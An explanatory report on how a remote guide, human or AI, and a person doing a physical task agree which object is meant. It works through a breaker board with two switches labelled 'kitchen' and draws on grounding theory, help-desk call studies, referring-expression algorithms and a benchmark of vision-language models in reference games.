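# How a remote AI guide and a person agree on which object is meant during a physical task

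## What a remote guide and a follower must agree on

Remote guidance is help with a physical task from someone who is somewhere else. For example, a helpdesk technician talks a customer through connecting a router, or an emergency call-taker tells a bystander where to press on a wound. AI assistants that listen and speak, some with a live camera feed, now do this too. This report calls the human or AI giving the instructions the guide, and the person handling the objects the follower. Most of their exchanges concern particular objects, such as a valve or a cable, and if the two have different objects in mind, a correct instruction leads to a wrong action.

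For example, a follower who wants to replace a kitchen socket must first switch off the breaker that feeds it. The board has two rows of four breakers, and one in each row is labelled "kitchen". The lower one feeds the sockets. The guide does not know that there are two and says, "Switch off the one marked kitchen." The follower finds the label in the top row, switches that breaker off and says "okay". The guide moves on to the screws of the socket, which is still live. This is a silent misidentification: the follower has the wrong object and neither party notices.

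### Words, things and shared knowledge

"The one marked kitchen" is a referring expression, words a speaker uses to pick out a particular thing, called the referent. The guide means whichever switch cuts the power to the kitchen sockets, so the referent here is the lower switch, even though the guide has never seen it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, separate what a phrase means from what a speaker does with it. The distinction matters at the breaker board because the upper switch fits the phrase just as well as the lower one. This makes the upper switch a distractor, an object that the follower could mistake for the referent.

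*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test under which an instruction is ambiguous if more than one object in the image fits it, as "pass me the mug" is when several mugs are in view. Two objects fit the instruction about the breaker, but the guide can't see the board and counts only one.

Common ground is what both parties know and know that they share. Suppose the guide had an old photograph of the board showing both labels, and the follower could see the labels too, but neither had mentioned them. Each would know about the two switches, but that knowledge would not be common ground. If the follower said "the kitchen one's off", the guide would not know whether the follower had noticed the other switch.

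Grounding means making sure that the other party has understood something well enough for it to become part of the common ground. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) describe how, when people skip grounding, each side updates its own beliefs, the two sets of beliefs diverge, and the first divergence leads to the next. After that "okay", the guide believes the socket is dead and bases every later step on that belief.

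Computer vision researchers use "grounding" in a different sense. In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) define visual grounding as the ability to locate and identify objects or regions in a visual scene from a description or an instruction. For example, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images or video as well as text) does this when it draws a box around "the switch marked kitchen" in a photo. Much of the earlier work assumed that a phrase fits exactly one object in the picture, but they note that this is often untrue in real scenes.

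Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, distinguish two senses of grounding, perceptual and collaborative. A guide can achieve either without the other. On a voice-only call, a guide has no image to link words to, but a few good questions can still help both parties agree on the lower switch. A model with a perfect view of the board can correctly box both kitchen switches and still have no information about which one the follower thinks it is referring to.

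### How an instruction gets accepted

Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and several co-authors argued in the 1980s that saying something to a person is only half of telling them it. They called the whole act a contribution and divided it into two phases. In the presentation phase, the guide offers an utterance for the follower to consider. In the acceptance phase, the follower gives evidence of having understood it, and the guide registers that evidence. On their account, the guide has not told the follower anything until both phases are complete.

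Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener can be in. The follower may not notice that the guide spoke, may notice without hearing properly, may hear the words correctly without understanding what the guide meant, or may understand. The follower starts the acceptance phase based on the state they believe they are in, and that belief can be mistaken. The follower with a finger on the upper switch has heard every word and sincerely believes they have understood, so they say "okay" even though they have the wrong switch.

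Evidence of understanding comes in five main types, which Clark and Schaefer rank roughly from weakest to strongest. Applied to the board, the ranking looks like this:

| Type of evidence | What the guide might hear | What it tells the guide about the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | The follower stays on the line | Nothing |
| A relevant next step | "Which screw do I undo first?" | Nothing |
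| Acknowledgement | "Okay" | Nothing |
| Demonstration | "So, the one in the top row" | There are rows, and the follower chose the top one |
| Verbatim display | "The one marked kitchen" | The follower heard the label |

The strongest type on the list is nearly useless here, because the repeated words fit both switches. The computer scientist Traum objected to the ranking in *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, arguing that a demonstration usually gives better evidence than a display, which shows only that the listener perceived the words. The breaker case supports his objection, because a reply helps the guide when it adds something the guide did not say. Traum also doubted the second type, because a follower who carries on may be accepting the instruction or may be oblivious to it.

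Benotti and Blackburn list four things "okay" can mean: I am listening, I heard you, I see what you are referring to, or I have done it. They build on Clark's idea that success at a higher level is evidence of success at the levels below. If you ask someone to sit and they sit, they must have heard you, understood you and found the chair. This inference is less reliable for a guide who cannot see. A click down the phone line is good evidence that the follower has found a switch, but it may not be the switch the guide meant.

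The acceptances could go on forever, since each "okay" is an utterance that also needs accepting. Clark and Schaefer propose that they end because people expect each round of evidence to be weaker than the last. In one of their recorded conversations, a speaker reads out a book number, the partner repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the partner ends the exchange by saying thank you.

Traum's more serious complaint is about timing. If someone says "move the boxcar to Corning", the listener may answer "ok" at once, or the speaker may first add "and load it with oranges". An analyst can tell where the presentation ended only afterwards, which is workable when studying a transcript but little help to an AI guide that has to decide during the conversation whether to go on. Traum's remedy was to use smaller units, each a single utterance, so that a system can update its record of what both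 sides have grounded as they talk.

### When to stop checking

The two parties stop checking their understanding when they reach what Clark and his co-authors call the grounding criterion, the point at which both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs give the example of someone saying where they live. A listener who has to drive there will set a higher criterion than one making small talk at a party. The two parties can also set different criteria from each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) imagine a father teaching a five-year-old to work a machine, who keeps testing the child's understanding long after the child feels sure. A remote guide helping someone at a breaker board should likewise keep checking after the follower feels sure.

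People try to reach the criterion with as little joint effort as possible, counting all the work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, who developed their account around a task in which pairs of students arranged abstract figures, called this the principle of least collaborative effort. It replaced an older principle that the speaker should produce a description that was complete, brief and right first time. A rough description that the other person fixes often takes less work than a perfect one. Sometimes the speaker knows too little about the listener's situation to give a perfect one, and a remote guide is nearly always in that position.

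A guide can easily check whether a description is good enough by saying it as a question. If the guide says "the switch marked kitchen?" with a rising tone and then pauses, the follower can reply that there are two. Saying the same words flatly implies that the guide thinks the description is good enough, which puts pressure on the follower to accept it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that rejecting a description takes extra turns and may offend the speaker or expose the listener's own ignorance, so people put up with gaps in their understanding and even pretend to understand. A novice who sees two switches marked kitchen therefore has several reasons to pick one and keep quiet.

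Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose that people and robots should adjust their effort to the stakes instead of always minimising it. This differs from Clark's view less than it seems to, because Clark's grounding criterion already rises with the stakes. An AI guide is more likely to fail by skipping grounding altogether. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that language models produced fewer grounding acts than people and tended to presume common ground. That finding is about models from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

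### What the link carries

How much effort a guide needs to check that the follower means the same object depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight things a medium may provide: a shared place, sight of each other, sound, delivery without delay, sending by both people at once, turns in order, messages the receiver can review, and messages the sender can revise before sending. Face-to-face talk provides the first six, a telephone call provides those six except for the shared place and sight, and email provides only the last two.

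Their video example is the teleconference, where people mostly see each other, and they note that it may not show what the other person is doing or looking at. A remote guide needs to see the board, whether or not the video also shows a face. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) treats the view as a choice for the designers of a video link, who decide whether it shows people or objects, as well as the angle, level of detail and refresh rate. With this choice added, the framework covers the three set-ups in which remote guides usually work.

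| | Voice only | Still photos | Live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared place | No | No | No |
| Guide's sight of the board | None | As it was when the follower took the photo | As it is now, within the camera's frame |
| Sound | Yes | Only if a call runs alongside | Yes |
| Timing | Immediate | Each photo arrives after a wait | Close to immediate |
| Chance to review | None without a recording | Both can return to the photo | None without a recording |
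| Easiest check on the switch | The follower describes it | The follower circles it in the photo | The follower touches it on camera |

By voice alone, the guide learns of the second kitchen switch only if somebody mentions it. A legible photo of the whole board shows both labels before the guide speaks, and it stays available for the rest of the job. It does not show which switch the follower reaches for afterwards, and it is out of date as soon as anyone flips a switch. Live video can show the finger on the switch if the camera is pointing there and the label is readable. If the system keeps a transcript, an AI guide may also be able to review every word of the call, while the follower has to rely on memory.

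Clark and Brennan use these differences to identify eleven costs of communicating. The speaker bears the costs of planning and producing an utterance, and the listener bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both share the rest, which include the costs of delay, changing speakers, showing things, mistakes and repairs. Clark and Brennan predict that people will use whichever technique has the lowest combined cost for the pair in the medium they have. Pointing takes almost no effort face to face and is impossible by phone. Changing speakers takes a lot of effort in typed chat, so people try to do more in each turn, and a typing guide will be tempted to put "find the switch" and "turn it off" into one message. The cost of a mistake rises with its seriousness, so a good deal of extra talk is justified at the breaker board, where a mistake may cause an electric shock.

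### Who knows what

In all three set-ups, the guide and the follower start out knowing different things. The guide knows the procedure, including that the circuit feeding the socket has to be off before anyone touches the wires, and knows that some mistakes matter far more than others. The follower can see and touch the board, read its labels and count its rows. The job depends on knowing that the lower kitchen switch is the one for the sockets, and at first neither of them knows this. The two switches have the same label, so the follower cannot tell from the board, and the guide cannot work it out from general knowledge of wiring. They can work it out only together, once the guide knows that there are two switches and the follower knows that it matters which one is used. The follower may not think two identical labels are worth mentioning, so the guide has to ask.

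This determines the order of the guide's steps. The guide finds out what is on the board before naming any part of it. Once they have worked out which switch feeds the sockets, the guide describes it in a way that fits no other switch and that the follower can use, such as "bottom row, marked kitchen". The follower finds it, and the guide checks that it is the right one before either of them talks about moving it. The guide then keeps to the same name, because "the kitchen switch" and "the bottom breaker" can sound like two different things. While the follower acts, the guide watches or listens, and if something does not fit, they stop and settle which object each of them has in mind. Before a step that can hurt someone, the guide asks for evidence that does not depend on having picked the right switch, which here means a test at the socket itself that the power is off.

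## Finding out what is in front of the person

A guide that cannot see the breaker board has four ways to learn what is on it: ask for the make and the labels, ask the follower to describe it in their own words, offer a description for the follower to confirm, or ask for a photo. Guides usually combine these because each suits different conditions.

Asking for the make and model is most useful when the manufacturer built many identical copies. Once the person reads out a router's model number, the guide can find every socket in the manual. The guide learns much less from the model number of a breaker board, because the electrician who installed it decided which circuit went to which switch. Labels on the board help, and the person needs no expertise to read them aloud, but whoever wrote them may have got one wrong or used the same word twice.

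A free description works best at the start, when the guide does not yet know what to ask about. A follower asked to "tell me what you see when you open the cover" may mention the second kitchen switch, but probably won't if asked about "the kitchen switch." The drawback is that the follower decides what is worth mentioning. Offering a description ("You should have two rows of four switches, is that right?") works well when the follower lacks the words and the guide has good reason to expect a certain layout. The follower can answer in one word, which also makes it easy to answer without looking.

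A photo is best when there are many similar objects, or when their positions are hard to describe. The follower needs a camera, enough light and a free hand, and the guide must be able to read the labels in the photo. Live video also shows what the follower's hands are doing.

### How printer technicians work it out by phone

Researchers at Xerox's European research centre spent three weeks observing technicians at a call centre for office printers and copiers. *Designing Technology as an Embedded Resource for Troubleshooting* (Castellani, Grasso and colleagues, 2008) describes a typical call. The technician asked for the problem, built the customer's first answer into a fuller description, and then gave instructions while the customer reported the results. Customers rarely mentioned every symptom at once, and often the technician could identify the cause only by trying a remedy, so finding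 out what was in front of the customer continued until the end of the call.

*The Practical Indispensability of Articulation Work to Immediate and Remote Help-giving* (Crabtree, O'Neill and colleagues, 2006) follows one of these calls in detail. The customer reports poor prints with "sort of smudges on them". The technician opens the category "image quality" in a database of known faults and asks whether the smudges appear when printing, and then when copying. They appear in both cases, and she narrows the category to "smears and smudges". She can already tell that a dirty scanning glass is not the only cause, because it could spoil copies but not prints.

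She then asks for the "image counts" of the xerographic and fuser modules, two parts of the machine, and explains that these are the number of copies each part has made, in thousands. The customer goes to look, and after 48 seconds asks, "Where do I find them?" She explains the menus, and another 70 seconds pass. She asks whether the customer knows where the xerographic module is, and gives directions starting from the machine's front door, which is easy to find. The remedy fails and an engineer has to visit. For legal reasons the researchers could record only the technician's side, so the customer's words come from field notes.

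The customer in this call could see the machine but did not know what was worth reporting. Crabtree and colleagues quote Robert Taylor, who studied librarians and observed that a person asking for help has to describe "not something he knows, but rather something he doesn't know". Printer customers described symptoms ("chewing up the paper") or guessed at causes ("the rollers are stuck"), and Castellani and colleagues found that they often added details the technician did not need. Customers had no way of knowing that the type of paper might matter when the number of pages did not. The follower who sees two "kitchen" labels also does not know which details to report.

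Crabtree and colleagues compared the call centre with the help desk of a university library, where two users asked for something on "market intelligence". The librarian took them to a catalogue screen and began a title search, and one of them immediately said, "It's not a book." The librarian eventually found out that they wanted information on breweries. The printer customer could not see the technician's database, so could correct the technician's choice of category only if the technician mentioned it. A guide can partly make up for this by saying aloud what it thinks is in front of the follower. If the guide says, "So you have two rows of four, and one of the eight is marked kitchen," the follower has a specific description to correct.

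### Where the picture goes wrong

Printer technicians pictured the customer's machine by miming the actions as they described them, looking at images and menu maps, or walking over to a machine of the same model, since the call centre kept one of each. Castellani and colleagues point out that none of these aids showed the state of the customer's own machine or where the customer was standing. Instructions often led to confusion about which door the technician meant, or what something was to the left of. *Representations Can be Good Enough* (O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues, 2005) traces such breakdowns to three causes: the technicians' aids did not match the real machine closely enough, neither party could point at something the other could see, and the technicians could not directly see what customers were doing.

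The telephone made things worse because office phones were usually in private rooms and copiers in shared ones, so customers walked back and forth, passed instructions along through colleagues, or refused to troubleshoot. Mobile phones have since removed much of the walking, but a follower holding one has only one hand free for the job. A machine's history was just as hard to find out, because many people used the same copier. A technician might hear of a recent repair only because the customer happened to mention that an engineer had come the week before. Similarly, the wiring at a breaker board may have changed since the labels were written, so it is worth asking about.

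*Not That Button but the Other* (Beldad and Steehouder, 2012) describes a helpline call in which the caller pressed the wrong button. The study analysed 25 calls (750 minutes) to a commercial call centre and a university-level institute's helpdesk in the Netherlands, in which both parties spoke English as a foreign language. The agent wanted the caller to press F3 and described it as the right button, under the navigation button or the "top down button". The caller asked which button that was, and the agent said it was "the lowest button", on the front. The caller then reported pressing "the last one", with no result. The agent described F3 again as the lowest button, and the caller said "yeah" before realising that he had pressed a different one.

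The agent discovered the mistake because the wrong button did nothing. If the button had done something plausible, they might both have continued to the next step, which was formatting a hard drive. Beldad and Steehouder attribute misunderstandings like this more to wrong inferences and missing information than to poor English. They analyzed selected episodes closely and did not count how often each kind of misunderstanding occurred, so their study shows how these mistakes happen but gives no error rate.

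Two other episodes from the same calls show the weakness of offering a description to confirm. In one, a caller mentioned trouble with her system and her profiles. The agent said, "So you have problems with your profile," with a falling tone, and the caller replied "OK", which was not an answer. The agent got a yes only after repeating it as a question and adding that it was a question. In the other, an agent asked a caller how big a hard disk she wanted, and the caller had no idea beyond "something good". The agent offered "a default size to start with", and the caller said "yeah". When the agent checked again, the caller said "Sorry?" and then that she didn't know, "just something normal but good", so the agent had learned very little from her "yeah". A guide that offers a description of the breaker board may also get a yes that means little, and can make this less likely by asking a question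 that yes can't answer, such as how many switches are in each row.

Guides also miss information that followers give them. Steehouder and Hartman (2003), in *How can I help you?*, studied calls in which agents coached customers through programming a universal remote control. Many problems arose because agents ignored or misunderstood what customers told them, and because they did not explain what a series of steps was for. Explaining the goal might also improve the follower's reports. A follower who knows the aim is to cut power to the kitchen sockets has a reason to mention that two switches are labelled "kitchen".

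The Xerox group's own remedy was a picture that both parties could see. In 2005, O'Neill and colleagues proposed a two-way linked picture of the problem, having decided against video because it brings new problems of interaction. *From ethnographic study to mixed reality* (O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues, 2011) describes a system they built and tested around a shared 3D model of the device. This is practical for a manufacturer that has drawings of every copier it sells, but nobody has a 3D model of the breaker board in a particular house. The nearest equivalent is a photo that both parties can look at and mark. Unlike a manual, it shows the actual board, including any crossed-out labels.

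### When only one of them knows the object

Most early theories of reference assumed that both parties already knew the object or had it in front of them. Edmonds (1994), in *Collaboration on reference to objects that are not mutually known*, deals with cases where only the speaker knows the object. In one example, a speaker giving directions tells a driver to stay on route 2A until Lowell Street. The driver asks, "Is it marked?" The speaker thinks there is a street sign and adds that the intersection has lights, and the driver says, "Okay."

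The driver can't identify the intersection until the car gets there, but is now confident of recognising it, and on Edmonds's account this confidence makes the description acceptable. Edmonds built on computational work by Heeman and Hirst, which modelled Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's findings. *Collaborating on Referring Expressions* (Heeman and Hirst, 1995) describes a cycle in which the listener accepts a description, rejects it or postpones judgement. Unless the listener accepts it, either party can correct it, add to it or replace it. A listener who asks "Is it marked?" is postponing judgement and also suggesting what to add.

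The printer technician was giving directions when she explained where to find the xerographic module. At the breaker board the roles are reversed, and the guide has to judge whether "the one marked kitchen" would pick out a single switch. So instead of "Is it marked?", the guide asks "Is anything else marked the same way?"

Confidence can be misplaced in both cases. The driver may come to another intersection with lights before Lowell Street, and the person who gave the directions only thought there was a sign.

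### How much an answer is worth

A guide can learn much more from some questions than from others, and information theory can measure the difference. Suppose the follower has a finger on one of the eight switches, and the guide knows the layout of the board but considers every switch equally likely. The guide's uncertainty is three bits, because halving eight possibilities three times leaves one. An answer that had probability *p* removes log₂(1/*p*) bits. The value of a question is the average number of bits its possible answers would remove, weighted by how likely each answer is.

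"Is it in the upper row?" has two equally likely answers, each of which removes one bit of uncertainty. "Is it the second from the left in the lower row?" asks about only one of the eight switches. A yes would remove all three bits, but its probability is only one in eight. A no, with a probability of seven in eight, removes just 0.19 bits. On average, the question removes ⅛ × 3 + ⅞ × 0.19, or 0.54 bits, about half as much as asking about the row.

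Followers sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no. The value of a yes-or-no question is then *H*(*q*) − *H*(0.1), where *q* is the chance that the guide hears "yes" and *H*(*x*) = *x* log₂(1/*x*) + (1 − *x*) log₂(1/(1 − *x*)). The term *H*(0.1), about 0.47 bits, is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. For the question about the row, *q* is one half and *H*(*q*) is 1 bit, so the errors reduce the question's value by nearly half, from 1 bit to 0.53 bits.

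| Question about the switch under the follower's finger | Bits if every answer is right | Bits if one answer in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it in the upper row?" | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| "Is it marked kitchen?" | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| "Is it the second from the left in the lower row?" | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| "What does its label say?" | 2.75 | Depends on which labels the follower confuses |

The open question about the label gives far more information than the others, which are yes-or-no questions and can yield at most one bit each. If the other six labels all differ, the answer identifies the switch three times out of four. The rest of the time the answer is "kitchen", which two switches share, and asking about the row tells them apart.

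These values depend on what the guide already believes. Once the guide has said "Put your finger on the one marked kitchen," the finger is almost certainly on one of the two kitchen switches. Asking "Is it marked kitchen?" then gives almost no information, while "Is it in the upper row?" gives a full bit, enough to settle which switch it is. A guide that believes there is only one kitchen switch will see no reason to ask either question. A guide can choose good yes-or-no questions only after learning what the possibilities are, which is a reason to start with an open question about the whole board.

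The chance of error also grows with each question. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find one switch among eight if every answer is right. But if each answer has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a guide that trusts all three will pick the wrong switch about 27% of the time. Repeating a question helps little if the follower has misunderstood a word in it. Asking about something different, such as the label on the switch next to the chosen one, is a better test.

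### How well AI models find an object by asking

In *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Wang and Rambow tested how well vision-language models do this kind of questioning. They used a reference game, in which a director knows which items are the targets and a matcher has to pick them out. The model played the matcher and saw a grid of 12 to 18 similar pictures of dogs, baskets (two sets) or tangrams, the abstract figures that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also used. Its position was like that of a guide who has a photo of the breaker board and needs to find out which switch the follower is touching. A guide on a voice call has a harder job because it starts without a list of candidates.

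The experiment had four versions, which differed in how much description the matcher received at the start and whether it could ask questions. In the first, it received a full description from an earlier game between people and had to choose without asking questions. In the second, it received the same description and could ask questions. In the third, it started with only the least informative detail from the description and could ask for more. In the fourth, it received no description and could ask only yes-or-no questions. The table gives the percentage of items that each model matched correctly.

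| Model | Full description, no questions | Full description, questions allowed | One weak detail, questions allowed | No description, yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.5 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 67.8 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 37.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 60.0 | 58.4 | 26.4 |
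| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.8 | 50.5 | 44.0 | 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 47.9 | 49.0 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6 | 35.0 | 35.3 | 21.6 |

All eight models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones were public by December, so the scores are best read as a comparison between conditions. Every model did worst when it had no description and could only ask questions, even though it asked the most questions in that condition. The best score fell from 87.5% with a full description and no questions to 59.7% with yes-or-no questions alone. Gemini-3.1-Pro lost about 31 points between these two conditions and GPT-5.5 only about 6, so a model that is good at matching a description to a picture may still be poor at getting the description by asking. Asking more questions was not enough to do better, since Gemini-3.1-Pro asked more than GPT-5.5 when neither had a description and got fewer items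 right.

Identifying one picture among 12 to 18 takes between 3.6 and 4.2 bits of information, so four or five perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough if every answer were right. The games allowed ten turns, so a shortage of turns does not explain the low scores, but the director's answers may explain some of them. The director was another AI model, GPT-5.4, working from the human description and the pictures. When the matcher had no description, the director could answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so the matcher could not ask "What does it look like?" A real guide could ask that, and it is the most useful kind of question at the breaker board.

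Wang and Rambow repeated part of the experiment with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the director. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points when the matcher started with a full description and by 3.5 points when it started with one weak detail. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They did not repeat the yes-or-no version on these pictures with Gemini as the director, and they did not test any version with a human director.

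Even in its best condition, Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 6.8 points lower overall than the people in the games that supplied the descriptions, though it matched them on one set of baskets. The comparison is rough because the researchers kept only games in which people had scored well. Those people had also talked freely, and nobody knows how they would have done with only yes-or-no questions.

Some of the models could also have done better with different settings. GPT-5.4 reasons before answering only if the user turns reasoning on, and it was off in the main experiment. On the tangrams, with a full description and questions allowed, medium reasoning raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 60.7%, and high reasoning added less than a percentage point more. Without questions, reasoning made little difference.

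The models' confidence was an unreliable sign of whether they had enough information. Each model gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every choice. The scores tended to fall when the models started with less information, but accuracy fell further, and overconfidence was worst when the matcher had one weak detail or no description. An AI guide that stops asking questions once its confidence is high would therefore often stop too early, especially when it has the least information about what is in front of the follower.

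The models could revise earlier choices during the game but did so in fewer than 2% of matches. Of the 49 revisions, 26 replaced a wrong choice with the right one, 18 replaced one wrong choice with another, and 5 replaced a right choice with a wrong one. Gemini-3.1-Pro made 17 revisions, and 13 of them fixed a mistake. GPT-5.4 made six, none of which fixed a mistake, yet its confidence rose by an average of 11 points. None of the models revised a choice when limited to yes-or-no questions, the condition in which each had made the most mistakes.

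## Choosing a description the person can use

Suppose the guide now knows that two switches are labelled "kitchen" and that the lower one feeds the sockets. "The switch for the kitchen sockets" describes only that switch, but the follower can't use the description because nothing on the front of the board shows what each switch feeds. "The lower switch marked kitchen" also describes only that switch, and the follower can check both the position and the label by looking.

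*Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) sets three conditions for a good description. Every part of it must be true of the referent. For each distractor, at least one part must be false. The hearer must also know, or be able to see easily, that the first two conditions are met. The description based on the sockets fails only the last condition. So does the one in an example the paper borrows from Douglas Appelt, in which a woman on a bus tells a man she has just met to get off one stop before she does.

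### Building a description one property at a time

Dale and Reiter's method, the Incremental Algorithm, was part of IDAS, a program that wrote help texts for complex electronic machinery. The algorithm uses a list of attributes in a fixed order of preference, which for this machinery began with type, colour and label (the text printed next to a switch or indicator). It goes down the list and keeps an attribute only if it rules out at least one remaining distractor. It stops when no distractors are left, and adds a noun if the description doesn't have one yet.

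For the breaker board, the list needs one more entry, the row. If all eight switches are black, the guide starts with seven distractors and the steps go like this:

| Attribute | Value for the referent | Distractors ruled out | Distractors left | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Switch | 0 | 7 | No |
| Colour | Black | 0 | 7 | No |
| Label | Kitchen | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Row | Lower | 1 | 0 | Yes |

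The program then adds the noun "switch", which gives "the lower switch marked kitchen".

For each attribute, the program starts with the everyday word and uses a more specific one only if that rules out more of the other objects. In Dale and Reiter's example, the target is a small black chihuahua near a large white chihuahua and a Siamese cat. "Dog" rules out the cat just as "chihuahua" would, so the program keeps "dog" and adds "black" to rule out the white chihuahua. The result is "the black dog".

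The program never removes a property it has already chosen. Suppose the cooker's switch is red, and so is one other switch on the board. Colour comes before label in the list, so the program chooses "red", which leaves one distractor, and then adds "cooker" to rule it out. The result is "the red switch marked cooker", although "the switch marked cooker" would have been enough.

Dale had earlier proposed that a program always find the shortest description that works. A simple search checks every single property, then every pair, and so on. If the shortest description uses four of 20 properties, the search may check more than 6,000 candidates. If it uses five of 50, the search may check more than two million. A modern computer could do this easily for a breaker board, so speed is no longer much of a reason to prefer the Incremental Algorithm. Dale and Reiter's other reason still applies, which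 is that people also give longer descriptions than necessary, so listeners are used to hearing them.

If the guide's list of distractors contains errors, the description can be ambiguous even when the guide follows every step correctly. For example, a guide that wrongly assumes all eight labels are different will find that "kitchen" rules out all seven distractors, and will stop before considering the row.

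### Why people say more than they need to

In a typical experiment, people see a picture of a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, and are asked to identify the bird. Most say "the white bird", although there is only one bird. Dale and Reiter discuss several possible reasons. Pechmann's eye-tracking experiments showed that people start speaking before they have looked at all the other objects. A speaker who looks at the black cup first may say "white" to exclude it, then notice the white cup and add "bird", too late to take back "white". Speakers may also add the colour to help the listener, since colour is easier to spot than shape, or out of habit, because giving colour and type together has usually worked before.

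Extra detail helps when it speeds up the search. If the cooker's switch is one of only two red ones, "red" narrows the search to two switches before the follower reads any labels. The colour also gives the follower a second thing to check. A follower who hears "the red switch marked cooker" and finds a black one with that label has a reason to speak up.

Extra detail can also mislead. Dale and Reiter point out that if someone says "sit by the brown wooden table" in a room with one table, the listener may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. A follower who hears "the black switch marked kitchen" may likewise look for a switch of another colour. Each extra word also takes time to say, and the follower has to remember it while their hands are busy.

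### Weighing an extra word against the risk of confusion

The Rational Speech Acts framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, treats the choice of words as a trade-off between being understood and saving effort. The probability that a speaker uses the utterance *u* for the referent *r* is

*P*(*u* | *r*) ∝ exp(α[ln *L*(*r* | *u*) − cost(*u*)])

Here *L*(*r* | *u*) is the chance that a listener who takes the words literally and picks at random among the objects that fit will pick the right one. The cost term represents the effort of saying the words. The number α sets how strongly the speaker favours the better option, and at zero the speaker chooses at random. The sign ∝ means that the values for all possible utterances must still be scaled to add up to one.

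Suppose the guide is choosing between "the kitchen switch" and "the lower kitchen switch". For illustration, let α be 4 and let the word "lower" add a penalty of 0.2. A guide that knows about both kitchen switches expects the short description to work half the time, so its value is exp(4 × ln ½), or 0.0625. The longer one always works, so its value is exp(4 × −0.2), or about 0.449. The guide therefore picks the longer description 0.449 / (0.0625 + 0.449), or about 88%, of the time.

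Now suppose the guide has an electrician's note that puts the kitchen switch in the lower row, and believes it is the only switch with that label. The short description seems certain to work, so its value is 1, while the longer one's is still 0.449. This guide picks the short description 69% of the time. It reasons the same way as before, and the only difference is that it doesn't know about the upper switch.

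Many guides will be somewhere in between, suspecting that there could be another switch with the same label. Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman (2018), in *The division of labor in communication*, extend the framework to this case by averaging the value of ln *L* over the objects that might be hidden from the speaker. Applied to a board that really does have two kitchen switches, this gives the following results, if a follower who hears the short description picks one of the two at random:

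| Guide's estimate of the chance of a second kitchen switch | How often the guide says "lower" | How often the follower picks the wrong switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 34% |
| 10% | 37% | 31% |
| 50% | 64% | 18% |
| 100% | 88% | 6% |

The guide becomes more likely than not to say "lower" once the estimate passes about 29%, where the expected loss from confusion equals the penalty for using the word. That penalty should be very small compared with the risk of an electric shock. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.02 would reduce the threshold to about 3%.

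A higher α doesn't help a guide who has the facts wrong. With α at 10, the guide who knows about both switches says "lower" 99% of the time, but the one who believes there is only one switch leaves that word out 88% of the time, up from 69%. A more capable model that is missing the same fact could therefore choose the ambiguous description more consistently.

The follower could notice the problem, but only by thinking about what the guide can't see. In this example, a guide who knows about both switches says "the kitchen switch" only 12% of the time, compared with 69% for a guide who believes there is one. Hearing that description is therefore fairly strong evidence that the guide doesn't know about the other switch, and a follower who can see both labels should ask which one the guide means.

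### Objects the speaker cannot see

Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000), in *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, tested how well listeners do this. A listener and a director sat on opposite sides of an upright grid of 16 slots with objects in them, and the director told the listener which objects to move. Some slots had closed backs, so only the listener could see what was in them. In one layout the listener could see three candles, but the smallest was hidden from the director. "The small candle" therefore had to mean the smaller of the two candles they could both see. The listeners did not know that the director was a research assistant working from a script.

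Listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of these trials. In about a quarter of those cases they stopped and corrected themselves, and in the rest they picked it up and moved it. When the researchers replaced the hidden candle with something that didn't fit the description, such as a toy monkey, nobody reached for it. Even listeners who ended up with the right object had often looked at the hidden one first, and on average they took about a second and a half longer to decide.

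Keysar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 40 people to rule out the possibility that the listeners had lost track of which slots the director could see into. This time, the listeners put the hidden objects into the closed slots themselves. They still reached for the hidden object in 20% of the trials. Before each of these instructions, they mostly looked at the objects that both people could see, but once they heard the description, they also searched the closed slots.

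A follower at the breaker board has less help than these listeners, who knew exactly which objects the director couldn't see. The follower may not realize that the guide doesn't know about the upper switch, especially after sending a photo that happened to cut off the top row.

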